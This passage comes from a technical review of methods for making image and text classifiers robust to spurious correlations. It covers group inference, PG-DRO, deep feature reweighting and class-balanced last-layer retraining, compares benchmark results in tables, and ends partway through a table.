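EIIL therefore needs a reference model that relies on the shortcut, as Just Train Twice does, and its published scores also come from tuning on group-labeled validation data. Garg and colleagues list 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA, while Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, list 78.7% and 83.3%. Both sets of figures come from earlier papers. On Waterbirds, EIIL is well behind Just Train Twice by the lower figure and slightly ahead by the higher one.

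### Why the data alone cannot settle it

An algorithm that splits the data by a model's errors assumes that the feature the model relies on most is the misleading one. The training data can't confirm this assumption, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

A classifier has to decide whether a plant is poisonous from its leaf shape and its berry color. Half of the plants are poisonous. There are 1,000 training examples, 500 from the north and 500 from the south, but nobody recorded the region. Each cue errs equally often for both kinds of plant, and within a region the two cues err independently. There are two possible worlds:

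- In world 1, leaf shape is the core feature. It gives the right answer for 80% of plants in both regions. Berry color gives the right answer for 100% of plants in the north and 80% in the south, and might fail entirely elsewhere.
- In world 2, berry color is the core feature and gives the right answer for 90% of plants in both regions. Leaf shape gives the right answer for 90% in the north and 70% in the south.

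The table counts the plants for each combination, with the north first and the south second.

| Leaf shape | Berry color | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 400 + 320 = 720 | 405 + 315 = 720 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 + 80 = 80 | 45 + 35 = 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 + 80 = 180 | 45 + 135 = 180 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 20 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 |

Without the regions, the totals are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm that is given only the cues and the labels must produce the same classifier in both, even though each world needs a different one.

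ERM classifies by berry color because, when color and leaf shape disagree, color is right 180 times and leaf shape 80 times. In world 2 this is the best rule, with 90% accuracy in every group. In world 1 it scores 0% on the plants whose color indicates the wrong class, while classifying by leaf shape would score 80% in every group.

With this ERM model as its reference, EIIL would put the 100 plants with misleading colors in one environment and the other 900 in another. Berry color is then always wrong in the first and always right in the second. Leaf shape is right for 80 of the 100 and 720 of the 900, so it is 80% reliable in both and looks like a core feature. An invariance-based method would discard color and use leaf shape. That would fix the classifier in world 1 but lower the worst-group accuracy in world 2 from 90% to zero.

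A more cautious classifier does not solve the problem either. Suppose a test set draws 46.25% of its plants from the world 1 groups with misleading color, 37.5% from the world 2 groups with misleading leaves, and 16.25% from the world 1 groups with reliable color. Every combination of leaf and berry in this mixture is poisonous exactly half of the time, so any classifier scores 50%. It must therefore score 50% or less on at least one group in one of the worlds. A coin toss scores 50% on every group, and no algorithm can guarantee more without information about which world it is in.

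In *ZIN* (2022), Lin and colleagues generalized this argument, showing that it is impossible to learn the invariant features without environment labels unless the developer supplies additional information or an additional assumption. They propose using an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place each example was collected. If the plants came with their region, the algorithm could detect that one cue is equally reliable in the north and the south while the other is not, which would identify which world produced the data. The auxiliary variable must be one that the spurious relation varies with but the core relation does not.

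How much the argument matters in practice depends on how well the core feature fits the labels. In the plant example, the core feature gives the wrong label for at least 10% of plants, so even a good model makes errors that EIIL can split on. If the core feature is nearly perfect and easy to learn, as when Nam and colleagues trained a network to name the colors of digits, the first model makes hardly any mistakes, and a method that acts on mistakes can do little harm. The danger is greatest when the core feature is hard to see or the labels are noisy, which is common in medical data.

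### What a few labels add

A small number of group labels resolves the ambiguity, because whoever adds them must choose which attribute the model shouldn't rely on. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), a 2022 method, uses semi-supervised learning to train a network to predict that attribute, such as the background, from a small set of images with group labels and the training images without them. SSA then combines each image's predicted attribute with its known class to form groups, and trains a classifier with group DRO.

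Ghosal and Li's method, PG-DRO, changes the last step. A landbird photographed on a beach may have both land and water behind it, and the attribute network may give water a probability of 60%. SSA would count the image entirely as a landbird on water. PG-DRO counts 0.6 of it there and 0.4 as a landbird on land. If Q_g(x) is the probability that example x belongs to group g, and ñ_g is the sum of those probabilities over the training set, the objective is

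min_θ max_g { (1/ñ_g) Σᵢ Q_g(xᵢ) · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C/√ñ_g }

The last term is the same size adjustment as in group DRO, but it uses the expected group size instead of the counted one. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is ordinary group DRO.

Ghosal and Li compared the methods when all, a tenth, or a twentieth of the usual validation set had group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The JTT and SSA figures come from the SSA paper.

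| Dataset | Share of validation set labeled | JTT | SSA | PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 86.7 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 86.9 | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 76.0 | 87.1 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | 100% | 81.1 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CelebA | 10% | 81.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | 5% | 82.2 | 86.7 | 89.4 |

PG-DRO reached 89.2% on Waterbirds with labels for only 5% of the validation set, about 60 images. Group DRO reached 90.7% with labels for all the training and validation images. So few labels are probably enough because the network only has to recognize the attribute. Every training example already has a class label, which supplies the other half of the group. A random 5% of CelebA's validation set would contain fewer than ten blond men, who make up under 1% of the dataset, but it would contain hundreds of men.

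Ghosal and Li tried five ways of predicting the attribute on each of the two datasets. Soft groups beat hard ones in nine of the ten comparisons, by a modest 1.0 to 3.0 points, and tied in the tenth. One of the five predictors was zero-shot, so it needed no labeled examples of the attribute, although somebody still had to name it. With this predictor, PG-DRO reached 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA.

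Ghosal and Li attribute the advantage partly to images that are ambiguous, but their simulation suggests a second cause. They generated 4,000 points, 95% of them in the majority groups, and trained the attribute predictor on 100. It gave uncertain predictions for many minority points and predicted the wrong attribute for some of them. Worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with hard labels, which discard this uncertainty, and 90.8% with soft labels, which keep it. Soft groups may therefore help mainly by limiting the damage from a weak predictor. On CelebA, PG-DRO also scored 1.3 points above group DRO with true labels, but both figures come from a few runs with standard deviations of about one point, so the two are best treated as equal. On CivilComments the lead was larger, 73.6% against 69.1%.

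A developer may have good reason not to predict the attribute. If the groups are defined by race or gender, some people will have chosen not to disclose them, and guessing overrides that choice. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, avoid guessing for this reason. Their method, Worst-off DRO, uses group labels for about 10% of the training data and prepares for the least favorable way of filling in the rest:

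min_θ max_q max_ĝ Σ_g q_g · [ Σᵢ ĝᵢ(g) ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σᵢ ĝᵢ(g) ]

ĝᵢ(g) is the fraction of example i assigned to group g. These fractions must agree with the known labels, and each group's total share of the data must stay within a tolerance of its estimated share. Within these constraints, the maximization can set the fractions freely, so it tends to move high-loss examples into small groups that already have a high weight. If the true groups satisfy the constraints, this objective is at least as large as the group DRO loss under the true labels, so lowering it also limits that loss.

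With N training examples, K of them labeled, the true groups satisfy the constraints with a probability of at least

1 − 2·exp(−2Nε²) − 2·exp(−2Kδ²)

where the tolerance is ε + δ. Waterbirds has N = 4,795, and Lokhande and colleagues labeled K = 508. Choosing ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 gives a probability of about 80%, but the tolerance is then seven percentage points. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so the constraint would allow that group to hold anything from nothing to more than 8%. For the smallest groups, which are the ones that matter, the guarantee allows almost anything. It also assumes that labels are missing at random, which is doubtful if people who withhold their race or gender differ from those who don't.

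The measured gains were small. The table shows minority-group accuracy in percent. The colored-digit data have three groups. The income data come from a census and have four groups, defined by race and sex.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored digits | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60 | 45 | 13 | 68 |
| Group DRO on the labeled 10% only | 44 | 40 | 36 | 67 |
| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 49 | 39 | 71 |
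| Group DRO with all labels | 83 | 80 | 50 | 82 |

On both photo datasets, Worst-off DRO closed less than a quarter of the gap between ERM and fully labeled group DRO. Group DRO did badly when trained on only the labeled part of Waterbirds because that part had just five images from the smallest group. PG-DRO did far better with about 60 labels, but the comparison is rough because its labels came from the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, and because Lokhande and colleagues tuned differently. They kept the five settings with the best overall accuracy, then chose the one with the best minority accuracy, which also requires group labels. Still, most of the difference probably comes from PG-DRO predicting the attribute, since Worst-off DRO guards against every possible assignment, which is much more pessimistic.

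### New signals, 2024 to 2026

Later methods return to the setting in which nobody labels the training groups, and they differ mainly in the signal that separates them.

For each image, ExMap (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) computes a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to an ERM model's decision. It clusters the heatmaps into pseudo-groups and refits the network's last layer so that every pseudo-group counts equally. This assumes that a decision based on the lake behind a bird produces a different heatmap from one based on the bird itself. The assumption is reasonable for a background or a hospital's metal token. It is less clearly reasonable for a cue spread over the whole object, such as a digit's color, which Garg and colleagues say heatmaps cannot meaningfully highlight.

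XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), trains two networks on separate halves of the training data and looks at the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half. A network cannot have memorized an example it never trained on, so these mistakes stay informative for longer than its mistakes on its own half.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use distance. Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), computes the average feature vector, or center, of each class and flags any example that lies closer to the center of another class than to its own. They derive when this works in a simple model. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1 and agree with probability ρ. An example's features are B·a, y and some noise, where B is the strength of the spurious feature. The center of class y is then ((2ρ − 1)·B·y, y), with zeros for the noise. The center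 of the other class is its mirror image, so an example is closer to its own center exactly when its inner product with that center is positive. The inner product is

(2ρ − 1)·B² · (a·y) + 1

For a majority example, a·y = 1 and the result is always positive. For a minority example, a·y = −1 and the result is negative only if (2ρ − 1)·B² is greater than 1. B must therefore exceed about 1.05 at the 95% correlation of Waterbirds, and about 2.2 at a 60% correlation. If B is below the threshold, every result is positive and the method finds no groups. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits NSF when the shortcut is weak.

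After identifying the groups, NSF estimates where the center of each class would be if both groups were equally common. It learns a linear adjustment of the features that pulls each example toward that corrected center, then trains a new classifier on a balanced sample. On Waterbirds, the adjustment alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, balanced sampling alone raised it to 86.9%, and the two together raised it to 91.4%. When Li and colleagues learned the adjustment from random groups instead, accuracy was only 74.0%, so the adjustment does depend on the identified groups. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.9%. Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.4%, and group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 74.5%.

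Garg and colleagues also infer groups from the first model's mistakes, but they build those groups into the network. Their neural classification tree trains for one to three epochs, then splits each class into an "easy" branch for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. Each branch gets its own output unit. After further training, and sometimes a second round of splitting, the highest-scoring unit gives both the class and the branch, so a user can see which latent group the model assigned to a photograph.

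They argue that the hard branch should consist mostly of minority examples. If the correlation is 95% and the first model follows the shortcut for 98% of examples, minority examples make up 0.98 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 72%, of its errors. The real branches were less pure. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the easy branch kept 92.3% of landbirds on land. But the training data has 19 times as many landbirds on land as on water, so if the other 7.7% went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the landbirds on water there by almost two to one.

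Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, accept that pooled data cannot identify the invariant features without an added assumption, and they base their assumption on the geometry of the network's features. After a short period of ordinary training, they compute each example's margin, its similarity to its own class average minus its similarity to the other class's average. They split the training data at the median margin, treat the two halves as environments, and continue training with two penalties, the IRM penalty and the variance of the loss between the halves. Finally, they freeze several checkpoints, fit a new last layer to each on group-labeled validation data, and keep the best.

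The median split cannot isolate the minority groups. The lower half of the Waterbirds training set has 2,398 images, and the minority groups have 240 in total, so at least 90% of that half comes from the majority groups. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the low-margin examples went against the shortcut, but that is only possible in data where such examples are much more common than in the training set.

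The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Wang and colleagues are the source for XRM, and Garg and colleagues for GEORGE and ExMap.

| Method | What separates the groups | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Clusters of features | None | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| ExMap | Clusters of heatmaps | None | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| XRM with group DRO | Mistakes on held-out halves | None | 88.1 | 89.1 |
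| NSF | Distance to class centers | None | 91.1 | 84.3 |
| Neural classification tree | Early mistakes | None | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| ProME | Margin between class averages | Validation, for fitting and selection | 93.1 | 89.3 |

Methods that use no group labels now come close to the worst-group accuracy of group subsampling (89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA), which needs a group label for every training example. They improve on GEORGE by a wide margin, but the ERM model that Idrissi and colleagues tuned with validation group labels already reached 85.5% and 79.7%. Label-free methods from 2024 onwards beat that baseline by 3 to 7 points on Waterbirds and 5 to 9 on CelebA.

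Methods described as needing no group labels can also use group information indirectly. NSF learns its adjustment from the validation data, and the balanced Waterbirds validation set has a far larger share of minority examples than the training set. Garg and colleagues choose their settings by accuracy on the groups that the tree has formed, but how reliable this is depends on the dataset.

Nearly all of these signals rely on the assumption that the feature a briefly trained network prefers is spurious, which is false in world 2 of the plant example. It is also false, in a mild way, in the digits test, where the rare eights are not especially hard because no shortcut works against them. There the tree's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, no better than ERM's 93.9%, while the two clustering methods, GEORGE and ExMap, reached 95.7% and 96.7%. When the shortcut was very strong, in a set of colored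 digits where color matched the class 99.5% of the time, the tree scored 72.9% on its worst group and ERM scored 0%. GEORGE beat the tree on both digit sets, and on skin lesions the tree's AUROC was 0.959 against ERM's 0.957, although Garg and colleagues write that the tree improves on ERM and GEORGE on almost every benchmark.

On CivilComments, class balancing could account for most of the gain attributed to inferred groups. NSF reached 79.5% and ProME 78.7%, about nine points above group DRO with true group labels. But LaBonte and colleagues reached 77.6% by balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without inferring groups. NSF's final balancing step and ProME's new last layer both also change how much weight the rare toxic class gets.

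Wang and colleagues' own controls give the clearest evidence on how much the inferred groups contribute to ProME. They ran four versions of the first stage on Waterbirds, changing the signal, the network that supplied it, or the penalty. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after fitting the new last layer on group-labeled validation data.

| First stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
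| Margin from the network in training | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Loss instead of margin | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Margin from a separate, frozen network | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |

Without the penalty, the loss is the average over two equal halves, which is ERM, so that version trains without using the inferred groups. It finished at 90.7%, within the noise of the other three. The method of finding the groups changed the result by up to 12 points before the last layer was replaced and by about one point afterwards.

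## Why can retraining only the last layer be enough, and when is it not?

In the ProME controls, four networks trained in different ways scored within 1.3 points of one another once each had a new last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues offered an explanation for this kind of result in 2022. They argued that a network trained with ERM usually learns both the core and the spurious feature, and that it makes mistakes on minority groups mostly because of how much weight its last layer gives to each.

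A ResNet50 turns each image into a list z of 2,048 numbers, called features. In a two-class task, the last layer computes a score w·z + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. If some features track the bird and others track the background, new weights could make the classifier ignore the background without changes to any other layer.

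### Is the core feature still there?

Kirichenko and colleagues tested ERM models on two versions of the Waterbirds test images, one with the original backgrounds and one with the birds on a plain gray background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for models that differed only in their training images.

| Training images | Usual backgrounds | Gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
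| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third model never saw a mismatched bird and background during training, yet with the background removed it recognized birds almost as well as a model trained only on gray images. The network in the last row had no shortcut to learn and still reached only 75.2% on ordinary photographs, so the errors in the first column probably come partly from unfamiliar backgrounds and not only from the shortcut.

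The score for a whole image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a made-up example, a waterbird contributes +2 and a forest −3, so the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". Shrinking the background's contribution enough would correct the answer, even if the network got no better at recognizing birds.

Waterbirds is a lenient test because the networks start from ImageNet weights that already distinguish many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on the Dominoes datasets. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious attribute. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on their worst group.

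To test whether such a network had still learned anything about the bottom half, they fitted a new linear classifier to its features on group-balanced data, a procedure called decoding. When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, decoding recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. When they agreed in 100%, decoding still worked for digits and clothing but not for cars and trucks.

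The clothing result is weaker than it looks. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves only and decoded the bottom halves in the same way, which gave 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. At 100% agreement, only the digit network did clearly better than its control, with 99% against 92%. The clothing network may have had only general shape detectors, which help tell coats from dresses. At 99% agreement, though, all three networks did better than their controls, so one exception in a hundred training images was enough for a network to learn the core feature.

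Decoding also gets worse as the shortcut gets stronger. On colored digits, its worst-group accuracy was 93.8% when color and class agreed in 80% of the training images, 80.4% when they agreed in 99.5%, and 77.3% when they always agreed. ERM scored 0% in the last two cases.

### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns decoding into a training method. It needs a held-out set, meaning data that the network did not train on, with group labels. The benchmark version uses the validation data and works as follows:

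1. Train the whole network on the training data with ERM, without balancing or early stopping.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, compute the features of the validation examples, and rescale each feature to mean zero and variance one.
3. Keep all the examples of the smallest validation group and draw equally many at random from each other group.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this balanced subset by logistic regression with an ℓ₁ penalty.
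5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1 and m examples in the subset, the fourth step solves

min over w, b: (1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The ℓ₁ penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier drops the corresponding features. This matters because DFR fits 2,048 weights on Waterbirds with only about 500 images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits also raised accuracy on CelebA from about 85% to 88.6%. The only setting to tune is λ, which Kirichenko and colleagues chose by fitting on one half of the validation data and scoring on the other.

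The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the same group information as DFR.

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| SSA | Validation | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | Training | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

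DFR matches group DRO on three datasets and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy is 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than ERM's. DFR trains on the validation group labels, which group DRO and Just Train Twice use only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has these labels should use them to fit the model. That is reasonable advice for a developer, but training on the labels still makes a comparison with Just Train Twice unequal.

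The extra information is considerable on some datasets. The 500 balanced Waterbirds images include roughly 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the 56 in the training set. The MultiNLI validation set has 82,462 sentence pairs, 40% as many as the training set, so the labeled set DFR needs there is not small, even though each balanced subset uses only 3,678 pairs.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested two ways for DFR to reuse the training data instead, both with group-balanced subsets. For the last row below, they removed the minority groups from the data before training the network and added them back only to retrain the last layer.

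| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Training data the network had already seen | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Training data, minority groups new to the network | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

On CelebA, it was better for the network never to have seen a blond man than for the last layer to learn from blond men the network had already trained on. Memorization is the likely reason. A network that has fitted a particular photograph produces features that make it easy to classify, and a last layer fitted to those features gets a misleading picture of new blond men. (How far retraining works without group balance is the subject of the next section.)

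DFR can work well even when the ERM model it starts from has poor worst-group accuracy. With one set of training options, an ERM model had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% on Waterbirds, and retraining its last layer raised this to 88.0%. Retraining more layers did not help. In a separate set of runs on Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers gave the same 93.1% as retraining only the last one, retraining the final block of layers gave 90.7%, and retraining the whole network from scratch on the balanced validation images gave 35.6%. Several hundred images are enough to reweight existing features but far too few to learn new ones.

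### Do group robustness methods learn better features?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to examine what group DRO adds if ERM features are already good enough. They trained networks with ERM, with group DRO, and with losses weighted by class or group size, then gave every network a new last layer in the same way. Any remaining differences must come from the features.

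Across six image and text datasets, no method's features beat ERM's by more than one or two points after last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, for example, group DRO with early stopping had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% before retraining, against 68.8% for ERM. Afterward, ERM had 91.1% and group DRO 90%.

DFR also did not improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that group DRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer. When group DRO models trained for too long, their worst-group accuracy dropped, but retraining the last layer reversed most of the drop, so the networks still represented the core feature. Early stopping, which group DRO depends on, therefore seems to protect the last layer more than the layers below it.

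Waterbirds is weak evidence for this argument. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer for Waterbirds, and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. Because that leaves little room for any training method to improve the features, they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. CelebA is a better test, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1% there with ImageNet features alone and 88.3% after training on CelebA.

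Izmailov and colleagues trained 236 networks on four image datasets and found that the choice of network mattered more than the choice of training method. On Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of satellite images, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, and the relation was nearly linear. The newer ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ERM and DFR. On chest X-rays, the fourth dataset, the relation was weak and DFR often brought no improvement. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that those networks had already weighted their features correctly.

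### Where reweighting runs out

A new last layer can use only the features that the earlier layers provide. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, because 4,795 images are too few to learn what birds look like. On CelebA, which is 34 times larger, the same experiment gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%.

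Retraining only the last layer can be insufficient for a large pretrained network too. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture rather than shape. On test images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a standard ResNet50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Training the whole network on images whose original texture had been replaced raised that to 81.4%. Retraining only the last layer on the same images raised it to 34.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

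Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Colored patches stuck to the skin appear in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. For validation and testing, they pasted patches onto photographs of malignant lesions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

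| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raises accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that did worst under ERM. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy of any group under each method. After DFR, that is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch, so the gain is 13 points rather than 21.

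These figures also make it unclear what DFR corrected. If the ERM model had used patches as evidence that a lesion was benign, pasting a patch onto a malignant one should have lowered its accuracy, but its accuracy on malignant lesions is about the same with and without a patch. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, so class imbalance may explain most of ERM's errors. After DFR, the model is most accurate on malignant lesions with a patch. One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones and the new last layer learned to treat them as evidence of malignancy.

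Le and colleagues found that DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. This is less striking than they suggest, since an ℓ₁ penalty generally keeps no more features than there are examples to fit, and the balanced skin set has 240. Their activation maps, which mark the parts of an image that a feature responds to, are more informative. Some features responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when the image had no patch and to the patch when it had one, and DFR kept some of these.

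A linear classifier can still work when features mix the lesion and the patch. If one feature measures lesion plus patch and another measures the patch alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. The switching features are harder to repair because, once they respond to the patch, they no longer carry information about the lesion, and no choice of weights can recover it. Le and colleagues caution that their findings on skin images may not generalize and that activation maps can be inaccurate.

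### Recovering features from earlier layers

If the network discards useful information before its last layer, a classifier could use features from earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fit a linear classifier to the features of all layers on group-balanced data, with a penalty that removes whole features at a time. They then fit a new classifier to the features with the largest weights.

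Compared with DFR, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, another skin-lesion dataset, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 is no larger than the variation between runs, and the CelebA result is about the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported for plain DFR. Most of the selected features also came from the late layers. So far there is little sign that ERM networks discard much information that matters on these benchmarks.

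### Changing the features during training

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, train the features themselves to suit a robust last layer. They start from the average feature vector of each group. The spurious direction, Δ_spur, is the difference between the averages of two groups with the same label and different backgrounds. The core direction, Δ_core, is the difference between two groups with the same background and different labels. For a classifier with weights β, they define

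S = β·Δ_spur / ‖β‖_Σ and C = β·Δ_core / ‖β‖_Σ

where ‖β‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the classifier's scores. S measures how far a change of background moves the score and C how far a change of bird moves it. In the usual case, where the minority groups do worst, the worst-group error is

Φ(½S − ½C)

with Φ(t) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. This follows if the features of every group are spread in a bell curve of the same shape and the threshold sits in the middle. A bird then places an example ½C on the correct side of the threshold, and a misleading background moves it ½S back.

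Suppose C is 4 and S is 2. Majority examples lie on average 3 standard deviations from the threshold, and 0.1% of them are misclassified. Minority examples lie on average 1 standard deviation away, and 16% are misclassified. If S is zero, the error rate is 2.3% in every group.

DFR can lower S only by changing β, because it keeps the directions fixed. That works well when the two directions are far apart in feature space. If they nearly coincide, any β that removes the background's influence also removes most of the bird's, and only changing the features can help. Park and colleagues therefore train the whole network on the group DRO loss plus λ_spur·S − λ_core·C. Their loss uses absolute differences between group averages, which drops the signs that the formula depends on, so the theorem is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.

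The method reached worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 76.8% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments, compared with 78.6%, 89.0%, 76.0% and 70.6% for group DRO. But group DRO's Waterbirds figure is far below the 91.4% it reached in 2019, and the main comparisons leave out DFR. The gains on harder data are more convincing. On digits whose color matched the label in 99% of the training images, the method reached 56.0% against 38.7% for group DRO, and with one group missing from training, 59.6% against 44.1%. However, the method needs a group label for every training example.

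### Rescaling the features

A cheaper option leaves the network alone and changes the geometry of its features before fitting the last layer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the common ℓ₂ penalty on squared weights. Take two independent directions in feature space, with variances of 25 and 1. A weight of 0.2 on the first moves the score as much as a weight of 1 on the second, but it costs 0.04 instead of 1. In general the penalty is proportional to

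Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where vₖ is how much the score varies along direction k and λₖ is now that direction's variance. Directions in which the examples differ a lot are cheap to use, and the background of a photograph is often one of them.

Whitening removes this discount by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and every direction has variance one. Rescaling each feature separately is not enough, because a hundred features that each carry a little of the background still add up to one direction with large variance.

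Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for the whitened classifier in a simplified model with more noise features than examples. In one of their examples, the spurious feature has five times the scale of the core feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The formula implies that the spurious feature then contributes about 2% as much to the whitened classifier's score as the core feature.

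On real data, Holstege and colleagues fitted class-balanced last layers to the features of ERM networks, without group labels. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped significantly on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. It improved DFR only on Waterbirds. They point out that on the other datasets DFR already relied much less on high-variance directions than ERM did, so whitening had little left to correct.

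The method assumes that high-variance directions are the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails on MultiNLI, where negation words may not form a high-variance direction and may even be needed to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

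## Does last-layer retraining still help without group-balanced data?

DFR fits the last layer on equal numbers of examples from every group, so its held-out set needs group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, balanced only the classes, which requires no group labels. Worst-group accuracy still rose sharply on some datasets, even when the held-out set was as unbalanced across groups as the training data. They called this a "free lunch" and left the reason as an open question.

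### Balancing only the classes

Class-balanced last-layer retraining works like DFR, except that it draws held-out examples equally often from each class instead of each group. LaBonte and colleagues used half of each validation set as the held-out set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The CivilComments figures are for the four merged groups, so they are not comparable with results for the 16 overlapping groups.

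| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM on training and held-out data | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Retraining without balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| DFR, in their implementation | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class-balanced retraining matches DFR on Waterbirds and comes close on CivilComments, but trails it by 13 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI. Retraining without balancing is worse than ERM on every dataset except Waterbirds, where the validation set has balanced backgrounds.

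LaBonte and colleagues got their "free lunch" result from a stricter test, in which they took the held-out set from the training data. They trained a network with class-balanced ERM on 95% of the data, refitted its last layer with class balancing on the other 5%, and compared the result with class-balanced ERM on all the training data. They tuned nothing, so neither method used group labels at any stage.

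| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all the training data | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
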